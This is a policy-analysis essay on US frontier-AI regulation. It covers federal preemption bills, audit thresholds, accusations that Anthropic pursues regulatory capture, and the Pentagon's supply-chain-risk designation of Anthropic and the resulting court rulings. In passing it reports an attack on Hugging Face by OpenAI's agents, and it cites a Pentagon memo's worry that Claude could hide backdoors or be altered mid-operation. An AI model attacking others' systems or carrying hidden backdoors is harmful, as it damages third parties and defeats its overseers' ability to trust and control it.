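On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would use floor preemption, which leaves stricter state laws in place (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also require more incident reports and add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

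Illinois's yearly audit, due to begin in 2028, shows how much the three versions differ. Suppose Congress had passed one of them at the end of 2026, and Illinois later decided AI was advancing fast enough to warrant an audit every six months.

| | Illinois's yearly audit | A later six-month audit |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Suspended until the end of 2029 | Unenforceable until 2030, or longer if Congress renews the freeze |
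| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Blocked, with no end date | Blocked, with no end date |
| FRONTIER Act with a floor | Survives only if it is stricter than the federal audit | Probably survives |

Illinois's current audit requirement might not survive even if federal law set only a floor. The July bill already requires a yearly audit of whether a company follows its own framework, so a court could find that the state's version added nothing. It could also be hard to tell which audit is stricter if, for example, the state's happened more often but gave the auditor less access. Trahan would need to specify in the bill who compares them and whether to judge a state law as a whole or requirement by requirement.

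A floor would also give companies less of the uniformity they want. If three states went beyond the federal minimum in different ways, a national developer would have to follow all three. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC thinks Congress can largely avoid this by matching the strongest protections in any state, which would leave states less reason to add their own. Courts could settle any direct conflicts in the usual way. Butler's approach seems plausible for the next few years, since the existing frontier laws are so similar. It would work less well if Congress then failed to update its law and states adopted different rules.

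### Who would accept a trade?

Companies mostly want preemption, but they don't all want the same kind. The US Chamber of Commerce backed a moratorium on state AI rules in 2025, according to S&P Global (2025). Two other trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Schruers says CCIA wants "a harmonized national approach", not preemption for its own sake. It's unclear whether a floor would satisfy him. Jung (2026) reports in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that Anthropic has argued that any preemption should be "construed narrowly", with doubtful cases going to the states.

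Safety advocates disagree about what they should accept. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called preempting state laws a "generational mistake" when the June draft came out. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts".

Bullock would accept a one-for-one trade in which Congress replaces state laws on catastrophic-risk audits, transparency and incident reporting with strong federal rules on the same subjects. Bullock's main argument is that if AI becomes a serious national security problem within a few years, the federal government will need experts and legal powers that it can't create in a few days. Bullock predicted that an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would support a clearly one-for-one version of the draft, or at least stop opposing it.

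The FRONTIER Act came fairly close to that trade. ARI still objected, but mostly to details, such as the lack of an end date for the ban on state laws and the delay before federal oversight would begin. Sponsors could fix both by keeping state laws in force until the federal duties start and by having the ban expire after a few years unless Congress renews it. Advocates who fear that Congress would never revisit a weak law might still refuse. They have some reason to, because three states have passed frontier AI laws since 2025 while Congress has passed none.

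The governors' position leaves room for a deal. On November 22 the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) announced principles from a bipartisan council led by Wes Moore of Maryland, Mike Braun of Indiana, Josh Stein of North Carolina and Spencer Cox of Utah. They want the federal government to handle national and international risks from AI development, and states to protect their residents and govern how people use AI. They also want independent safety reviews of advanced models, reports of serious incidents, and rules that don't favor large companies over small ones (Stanciuc (2026), in *‘Humans must stay in control’*). Their split between federal and state roles resembles Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act. But the governors urged Congress to be cautious about overriding state laws, and said they would judge any attempt by their association's principles of federalism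 (Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026)).

Thirty-six state attorneys general opposed a federal ban on state AI laws in the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*. That was before the FRONTIER Act offered state attorneys general a role in enforcing federal rules, which might soften some of their objections.

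Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. He still plans to reintroduce his Utah bill on safety protocols and incident reports, though it deals largely with catastrophic risks. That's consistent as long as Congress hasn't acted, but this approach could add to the number of state frontier AI laws while Congress negotiates.

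### After the November elections

The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. In September, the FRONTIER Act was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on the wider package in December. On November 22 he was still saying, "we actually could get this done this year". If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

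The July version, which would stop states from going further than Congress, will probably have less support in the new House. Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", and Trahan has since moved away from that approach. A bill that set minimum standards and let states exceed them would have better prospects in the House, but it would need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. It would then go to President Trump, who wants a single national rulebook and could veto it.

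None of the three speakers on the December panel expected Congress to enact a comprehensive AI law within a year. New York's and Illinois's frontier laws take effect on January 1, days before the new Congress meets, so any later bill that preempts them would remove duties companies already have.

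## Is safety regulation a way for leading developers to shut out rivals?

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a very broad definition of regulatory capture from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process through which special interests affect what the state does. Most lobbying would count, including lobbying by safety nonprofits. Anthropic faces the more specific charge that it asks for rules it can easily afford to follow and its rivals can't.

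Much of the cost of complying with a safety law is fixed. A company needs roughly the same lawyers, safety framework and outside audit whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If the law also requires a license before each release, a company with products already on sale can wait longer for one than a startup living on its investors' money. Open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights, can't comply with a rule that assumes they control every copy, which is the problem SB 1047's kill switch raised.

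*Law Proofing the Future* argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials have to ask those companies how it works. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that this can happen without corruption. It adds that lawyers, universities and the healthcare industry could also capture a central AI regulator, because AI threatens their incomes.

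A rule can protect the public and the largest firms at once. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a commentary hostile to AI regulation, recounts that Chicago's big meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it got American meat back into European markets. When Congress extended inspection in 1906, the big packers fought mainly over who would pay for it. Taxpayers ended up paying, and smaller packers had to meet the federal requirements too. This history explains why the big packers supported inspection, but it isn't an argument against inspecting meat.

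### The charge and the replies

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech about being both optimistic about AI and afraid of it. He said it was "inherently very scary" that what was happening inside AI systems was too complex for anyone to fully explain or predict. On October 14 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied to one of Clark's posts, accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blaming it for most of the "state regulatory frenzy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

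Clark found the attack "perplexing". He said that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help the whole industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei (2025) pointed out in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm startups, since tens of thousands of them used its products.

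That last argument applies only to startups that build products on Claude, which are Anthropic's customers. Startups that train models to replace Claude are its rivals, and Anthropic could want them to fail even if it wants its customers to do well.

Sacks renewed the charge in August 2026, when he said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices known for their queues. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him predicting that models would line up for testing, that this would slow the country down "horribly", and that China would win. Amodei replied that Anthropic tried "very hard" to write proposals that slowed frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

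The next month, when Amodei and Altman endorsed a slowdown, Sacks told them to go ahead without a law. He wrote that their companies had a "duopoly" at the frontier, so waiting for Washington would show that the endorsement was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) carries the full post. But more than two companies are in the race. Anthropic did put off training its next model this autumn. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

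After Amodei's essay of November 30, Sacks objected that the proposals would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are building. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes no cost figures from him.

If Sacks is right, we should expect large developers to lobby for these rules and small ones to lobby against them. We should also expect the rules to apply to small developers and cost them enough to harm their businesses, and fewer companies to enter the market.

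### Who has asked for the rules?

Until 2026, most large developers did not want safety laws such as SB 1047 and SB 53. This counts against the theory, because every incumbent would have gained from these laws if they kept startups out. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic gave it only lukewarm support after winning amendments. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 publicly. OpenAI said after the bill had passed that it could "live with it".

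If Anthropic had a commercial motive for supporting SB 53, it was more plausibly to burden other large companies than to shut out startups. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so the bill required less new work from it than from a company that took safety less seriously.

Events since the summer of 2026 fit the theory better. On September 9 OpenAI published an essay by its policy chief, Chris Lehane, that called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills. Malone News notes that the essay's final section was headed "Use the window". On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how capable AI may become. The same week, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told Axios there was "no path forward without regulation".

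The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July could also explain the timing. A company that expects regulation after an accident has good reason to help write it, whether or not it wants to keep rivals out. Limits on the most capable models would also bind the leading developers first. Rules that bankrupted Anthropic would not protect it from competitors, and President Trump suggested in September that regulation could do that much damage. According to WLRN, he asked who had ever seen an industry's leaders call for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's argument.

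### Who has to comply?

Anthropic's own proposals would exempt nearly all startups, and so do most of the duties in the state laws.

| | Training compute | Size of company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier transparency proposal | Not a condition | About $100 million in revenue, or about $1 billion in research or capital spending |
| California, New York and Illinois (most duties) | Above 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in revenue |
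| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | Above 10^25 operations | More than $500 million in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion in AI research spending |
| FRONTIER Act (heavier duties) | Above 10^26 operations | At least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |

Anthropic raised its revenue cutoff fivefold between its earlier proposal (PPC Land, *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*) and its June framework (Anthropic, 2026), whereas a company trying to burden startups would have lowered it.

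But the June framework also sets its compute threshold at a tenth of the states' figure. In October Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill based on the framework, and Sacks objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

He has a point about the compute figure. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for roughly $2 an hour. At those rates, training a model with 10^25 operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, which many startups can raise. Training one with 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million.

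So startups depend on the financial conditions for protection. While those remain, the framework covers only a few companies, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted. But they might not last. The framework calls for an agency to review the criteria at least once a year, and suggests that a test based on a model's capabilities may eventually make more sense than one based on compute. A startup with a small but dangerous model could then be covered.

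Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would make company size the main test from the start. They argue that rules tied to a model's training compute may quickly go out of date and would be hard for regulators to keep updating. A company-size test would protect startups more reliably, but it would also leave a dangerous model from a small company outside the rules. Every exemption involves this trade-off, because stronger protection for newcomers relies more heavily on the assumption that only large companies are dangerous.

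Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, thinks even rules that apply only to the largest companies are a problem. He expects those companies to write the rules because they have large legal teams, so a startup that grows large enough will have to follow rules its competitors designed.

### What an audit costs, with and without an exemption

Suppose the law requires a yearly audit that costs $5 million for a company of any size. The largest company in the table has $65 billion in revenue, which was Anthropic's annual rate in August 2026 according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites. The other companies and the audit's cost are invented.

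| Annual revenue | Audit's share of revenue, no exemption | Audit's share, exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 0% |
| $490 million | 1.02% | 0% |
| $510 million | 0.98% | 0.98% |
| $65 billion | 0.008% | 0.008% |

Without an exemption, the audit costs the startup a share of revenue 1,300 times as large as Anthropic's. If the startup keeps 10 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit, the audit uses up all of that profit. With the exemption, the startup pays nothing.

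The exemption creates a smaller problem at the threshold. A company whose revenue grows from $490 million to $510 million has to start paying for the audit. If its profit margin is 25%, the extra $20 million in revenue earns it $5 million, all of which goes to the auditor. With a lower margin, it would do better to stay below the threshold. This affects only companies near the threshold, and legislators could avoid it by phasing in the duties. The FRONTIER Act already ties its audits to a company's revenue and resources.

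Thorough audits could cost much more. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That $200 million a year is 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue, but it would be 40% of the revenue of a company just over the $500 million threshold. Anthropic chose to spend this, and no state law requires anything like it. Illinois's audit mostly checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. But Amodei now wants evaluators embedded in every frontier developer. So the charge that regulation shuts out rivals is stronger against the stricter rules advocates now want than against the disclosure laws that first provoked it.

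### Has anyone been kept out?

There is little sign so far that safety regulation has shut out rivals. SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force by December 2026. It was less than a year old then, and most of its duties apply only to companies that are already large. The duopoly Sacks complains about formed before any American law required developers to get a license or pass an outside test. Access to chips is the more obvious barrier to competition. Amodei concedes that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running powerful models takes so much computing power.

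Kahn compares AI with restaurants. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though a sandwich shop there has to follow more rules than OpenAI does at the federal level. Kahn admits that large chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but diners are still better off with food safety laws. The comparison is limited, because someone with modest savings can open a sandwich shop. A rule that discourages one company matters more in a market that only a handful can afford to enter.

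Exempt startups may also bear some of the cost. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, notes that startups dispute that revenue thresholds spare them, and thinks legislators should give more weight to AI companies' experience. For example, a startup may have to pay a lawyer to confirm that it is exempt, or a large customer may insist on the same audit that bigger suppliers have. The state laws count affiliates' revenue, so a small developer could lose its exemption when a large company buys it. A startup that builds on a covered model is also affected if the model's developer raises its prices, delays a release or withdraws the model.

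### Open-weight developers and the same test for everyone

In July 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei denied wanting to ban open-weight models or protect AI companies from competition, saying "that has never been my goal" (Quartz, 2026). He wanted mandatory safety testing for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed", according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei denies call to ban open weight models*.

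One option in Anthropic's framework would set a test that is harder for open models to pass. An agency could act when a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". Anthropic runs Claude on servers it controls, where it can block a request for help with a biological weapon and ban the user. If a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards. Two equally capable models could therefore get opposite results. In extreme cases the agency could order a developer to restrict access to a model already in use, which an open-weight developer would have no way to do.

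This doesn't make the test unfair, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is more dangerous when nobody can withdraw it. But companies that sell access to closed models, including Anthropic, would gain from the rule. The thresholds limit the harm, since open-weight developers below them would be exempt.

Anthropic's commercial interest is clearer in two other policies it supports. It wants the government to crack down on distillation, in which a company trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, and to keep advanced chips away from authoritarian governments. Both would make it harder for rivals, particularly Chinese ones, to catch up. In the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Don't let government pick winners and losers on AI* (2026), Jon Decker counts the chip controls as part of an attempt to "pull the ladder up". The national security argument for the chip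 controls may still be right, but both policies would protect Anthropic's lead more than SB 53 does.

### Capture through weak rules

Companies can also capture regulation by weakening it. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favored some goals over others. They most often mentioned agenda-setting, which is influence over which problems officials think about.

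Some safety advocates accused Anthropic of trying to shut out rivals with its draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only to prevent an imminent catastrophe of the scale set in the state laws. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the block, and no other agency could suspend the model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws.

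The blogger thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, concluded that Anthropic's policy team had put business interests ahead of safety. Charlie Bullock called the draft "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He found it "kind of wild" that the government wouldn't license the auditors, which raised the same worry about lenient audits as Illinois's law. He also suggested that the draft's shutdown power was weak for a reason that has little to do with profit, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse a stronger one.

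Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft didn't contain everything the company wanted and that it had taken the danger thresholds from California law. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Cimino's promise to narrow the preemption clause. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

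Sacks thinks the bill would burden too many companies, and the advocates think it would hardly restrain Anthropic. Both could be right, because paperwork can be expensive for a startup and still do little to make a frontier model safer.

Most people in this argument have a stake in it. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys" in 2025, is a partner at a firm that has invested in it (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Karpf thinks Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that his company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Guessing at Amodei's motives can't settle the matter, because he could profit from a rule he sincerely supports, and a rule proposed out of self-interest could still be a good one.

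The choice of auditor is a better place to look for capture. The American Conservative complains that METR, the nonprofit evaluator working inside Anthropic, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found that funder, is now an Anthropic employee, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is the company's president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and these ties don't show that its work is biased. But a company that picks its own auditor will always face suspicions of bias. Anthropic's June framework suggested paying evaluators from a common industry fund and randomly assigning the highly rated ones to developers. Startups would have no reason to object to either change, and Anthropic would lose some control over who audits it.

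## Did warnings about AI strengthen the Pentagon's hand against Anthropic?

In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a supplier from military work and that the government had previously used only for firms from adversary countries. Some critics see this as the clearest case of safety advocacy backfiring. They argue that after Anthropic spent years telling officials how dangerous AI was, the officials concluded that the government should control Claude.

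### The contract and its two restrictions

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms of use were looser than the public's. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI alone decides whom to kill. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude or stop it from breaking these terms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

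In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued by email that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

The emails stayed polite, but both sides were also arguing in public. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. The same month, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democratic governments. An Anthropic executive also asked a Pentagon contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, which news reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit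 Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to what Claude had done, but defense officials had begun to doubt they could depend on the company.

### The ultimatum

On February 24, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk, or Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential to it.

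Amodei announced on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customer emails. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such an order.

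The formal notice Anthropic received on March 4 was narrower. That day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the Pentagon's case against the company, emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying that "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement, and on March 9 Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington because the Pentagon had used two different laws.

### Two laws and two rulings

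In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the government's actions on March 26 while the case went on. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The government appealed, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

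The two courts then reached opposite results.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2011 defense authorization act | 2018 |
| Danger it covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation of a product by "any person" |
| Bad motive needed | In effect, yes | No |
| Ruling | Judge Lin struck down the designation on August 27 | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation, 2 to 1, on September 25 |

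Lin found that the government's whole rationale rested on a four-page memo by Michael, which warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By August the government had dropped that claim, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining reason was that officials didn't trust Anthropic, largely because the company had criticized them in public. Lin ruled that they had punished the company for protected speech. In a brief to the court, 38 employees of AI companies said the punishment could discourage experts from debating AI's dangers openly. That would harm AI safety even if Anthropic lost no business.

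The D.C. Circuit's decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress had meant sabotage and malicious code. Judge Gregory Katsas replied that Anthropic manipulates Claude by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but they considered motive irrelevant. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that it was enough for the court that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send the military an altered update. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, finding that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

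Under this ruling the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Other agencies may still use it. The boot company could use Claude to answer its customers' emails but not to work on an Army contract.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed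 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

There was no sign of a settlement by then. Michael told CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic had gone public the day before at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, but the dispute has not destroyed it.

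### The argument that advocates armed the government

The critics' reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Safety advocates and AI companies have told officials that frontier AI is comparable to nuclear weapons.
2. No government will let a private company decide how its military uses a weapon that powerful.
3. A government that believes the comparison will therefore coerce any AI company that sets conditions.
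4. So by promoting the comparison, Anthropic helped bring the Pentagon's action on itself.

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, made the most influential case for the middle steps. He argued that if AI is as powerful as Amodei says, a company building it is building a power base that could rival the US military. He said Anthropic could either accept a subordinate position or expect the government to try to destroy it. He also cited international relations, where he said "might still makes right", and called Anthropic "fundamentally misaligned with reality".

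*The Non-Proliferation Trap*, from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, puts more of the blame on the warnings themselves. It argues that AI companies used the nuclear comparison to present a few leading developers as responsible stewards of a dangerous technology, but didn't expect a government to agree that AI was too dangerous to leave unchecked and then reject them as its stewards. It also repeats the regulatory capture charge. The think tank expected Anthropic to settle on the Pentagon's terms, which hasn't happened.

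The conclusion holds only if the warnings changed what officials believed. The Pentagon had been using Claude for two years, and Hegseth told Amodei it had "exquisite capabilities". Officials could have decided from their own experience that they wanted full control of it. In that case, the conflict would have happened even if Anthropic had never mentioned nuclear weapons.

Two other critics made related charges. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen mocked people who had wanted government control of AI and were "now opposed" to it. Palmer Luckey, founder of the military contractor Anduril, asked whether "our elected leaders, or corporate executives" should regulate the military. He pointed out that even a term such as "you cannot target innocent civilians" requires somebody to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. Anthropic's terms would give the company some say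 in those decisions.

The court record provides some support for Luckey's worry. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, likewise objected to a crucial AI supplier reserving control over lawful military uses.

### Wiblin's replies

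Robert Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has long called for government oversight of frontier AI, answered all three men in an episode recorded the day before Lin's first ruling. Against Andreessen, he argued that people can support some government powers over AI without supporting every use of them. Someone might want a fire chief to have the power to close streets, for example, but object if the chief closed them to collect bribes. Advocates had asked for safety standards and oversight of how companies train AI, and supporting those doesn't imply that the Pentagon should be able to make a company assist with mass surveillance.

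He replied to Thompson that powerful governments may well crush companies that defy them, but that predicting this doesn't justify it, and that American companies can go to court. Lin's injunction the next day supported the point about courts, though the D.C. Circuit's ruling has since made Thompson's pessimism look more realistic.

Neither reply settles whether the advocacy backfired. The Pentagon's actions could be wrong even if they were predictable, and the advocacy could still have made them more likely. Even if Andreessen had been right that the advocates were inconsistent, that wouldn't show that their advocacy affected the Pentagon.

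In his other, more useful reply to Thompson, Wiblin asked what a government would do if it had really come to see AI as a privately owned nuclear weapon. It would presumably deal with the whole industry, stop designs from leaking to China, ask Congress for new powers and try to keep AI researchers on its side. Instead, the US government punished the company that had done most to warn it, over a contract. This is good evidence that it wasn't acting on that view of AI in February and March. Later in the year the government did act on the dangers of particular models, most notably in June, when export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two of them. But Michael had treated those dangers as separate from the contract dispute, telling CNBC in May that Anthropic's Mythos model was "a separate national security moment".

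Wiblin accepted part of Luckey's argument, agreeing that a military may reasonably prefer suppliers who don't set conditions and that this could justify ending the contract. But he thought crushing a company for declining to do work it opposed was a strange idea of democracy. He also cited a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to favor letting AI companies restrict military use as to favor letting the military use AI however it wants. Luckey's concern about who decides is serious, but the Pentagon could have addressed it by changing suppliers. That concern doesn't explain why Trump also told civilian agencies to stop using Claude.

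### Old powers and stated reasons

None of the legal powers in the dispute came from the safety campaign. Congress wrote Section 3252 because it worried that suppliers could slip malicious code into military systems, and it passed the other supply-chain law in 2018, five years before the open letter calling for a pause. The Defense Production Act is even older. Safety advocates had supported President Biden's use of it in 2023, which may have made it seem a natural way to deal with AI developers. But Biden used it to demand information, while Hegseth threatened to use it to demand a product and then chose the supply-chain designation instead.

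The court's reading of "manipulate" makes it legally risky for a supplier to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, at least when the Pentagon wants the model to comply. Safety advocates have encouraged such training, but companies would train their models to refuse some requests anyway, if only to avoid scandals and lawsuits.

The reasons officials gave had little to do with catastrophic risk. Trump accused "Leftwing nut jobs" of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the military. Hegseth complained of arrogance and of "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety. Neither mentioned nuclear weapons or the possibility that AI might escape human control. Michael's memo cited Anthropic's terms of use, its alleged demand for a role in approving operations, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and its questions about the earlier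 operation.

Safety researchers do share one of the memo's concerns. The memo called Claude a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and Anthropic's Jack Clark had warned a few months earlier that nobody could fully explain AI systems. But this concern can't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic, since its rivals' models are just as opaque.

In November 2026 Michael still blamed the terms of service, complaining that Anthropic wouldn't let the military use Claude to manage battles or develop weapons. RedState, which is sympathetic to the Pentagon, reports that Anthropic did permit weapons development.

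*'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank filed a brief that month urging the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case and citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats from frontier AI. This is the trap that Takshashila described. But the brief came from an ally eight months after the designation, so it may help the government keep the label but is weak evidence of why officials applied it.

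Amodei gave another explanation in a leaked memo to staff. He wrote that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic because the company hadn't supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had held to its two restrictions. He may be right about regulation, because David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had been attacking Anthropic over it since October 2025. If so, the advocacy hurt Anthropic by making political enemies, not by persuading anyone that AI was like a bomb.

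### Would a quieter company have done better?

OpenAI's case shows that warning the government about AI was not enough to make a company a target. Altman had signed the same 2023 statement as Amodei, which compared the risk from AI with nuclear war, and had asked the Senate to license powerful models. Yet OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

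OpenAI's terms also cast doubt on the Pentagon's stated reasons. Wiblin says OpenAI offered looser terms on how the military could use its models, but the Pentagon accepted the same termination conditions that it had supposedly found intolerable from Anthropic. So the fear that a supplier might end the contract probably wasn't decisive. Amodei dismissed the safety protections in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge. Because OpenAI was both more flexible and less confrontational, we can't tell from its treatment which mattered more.

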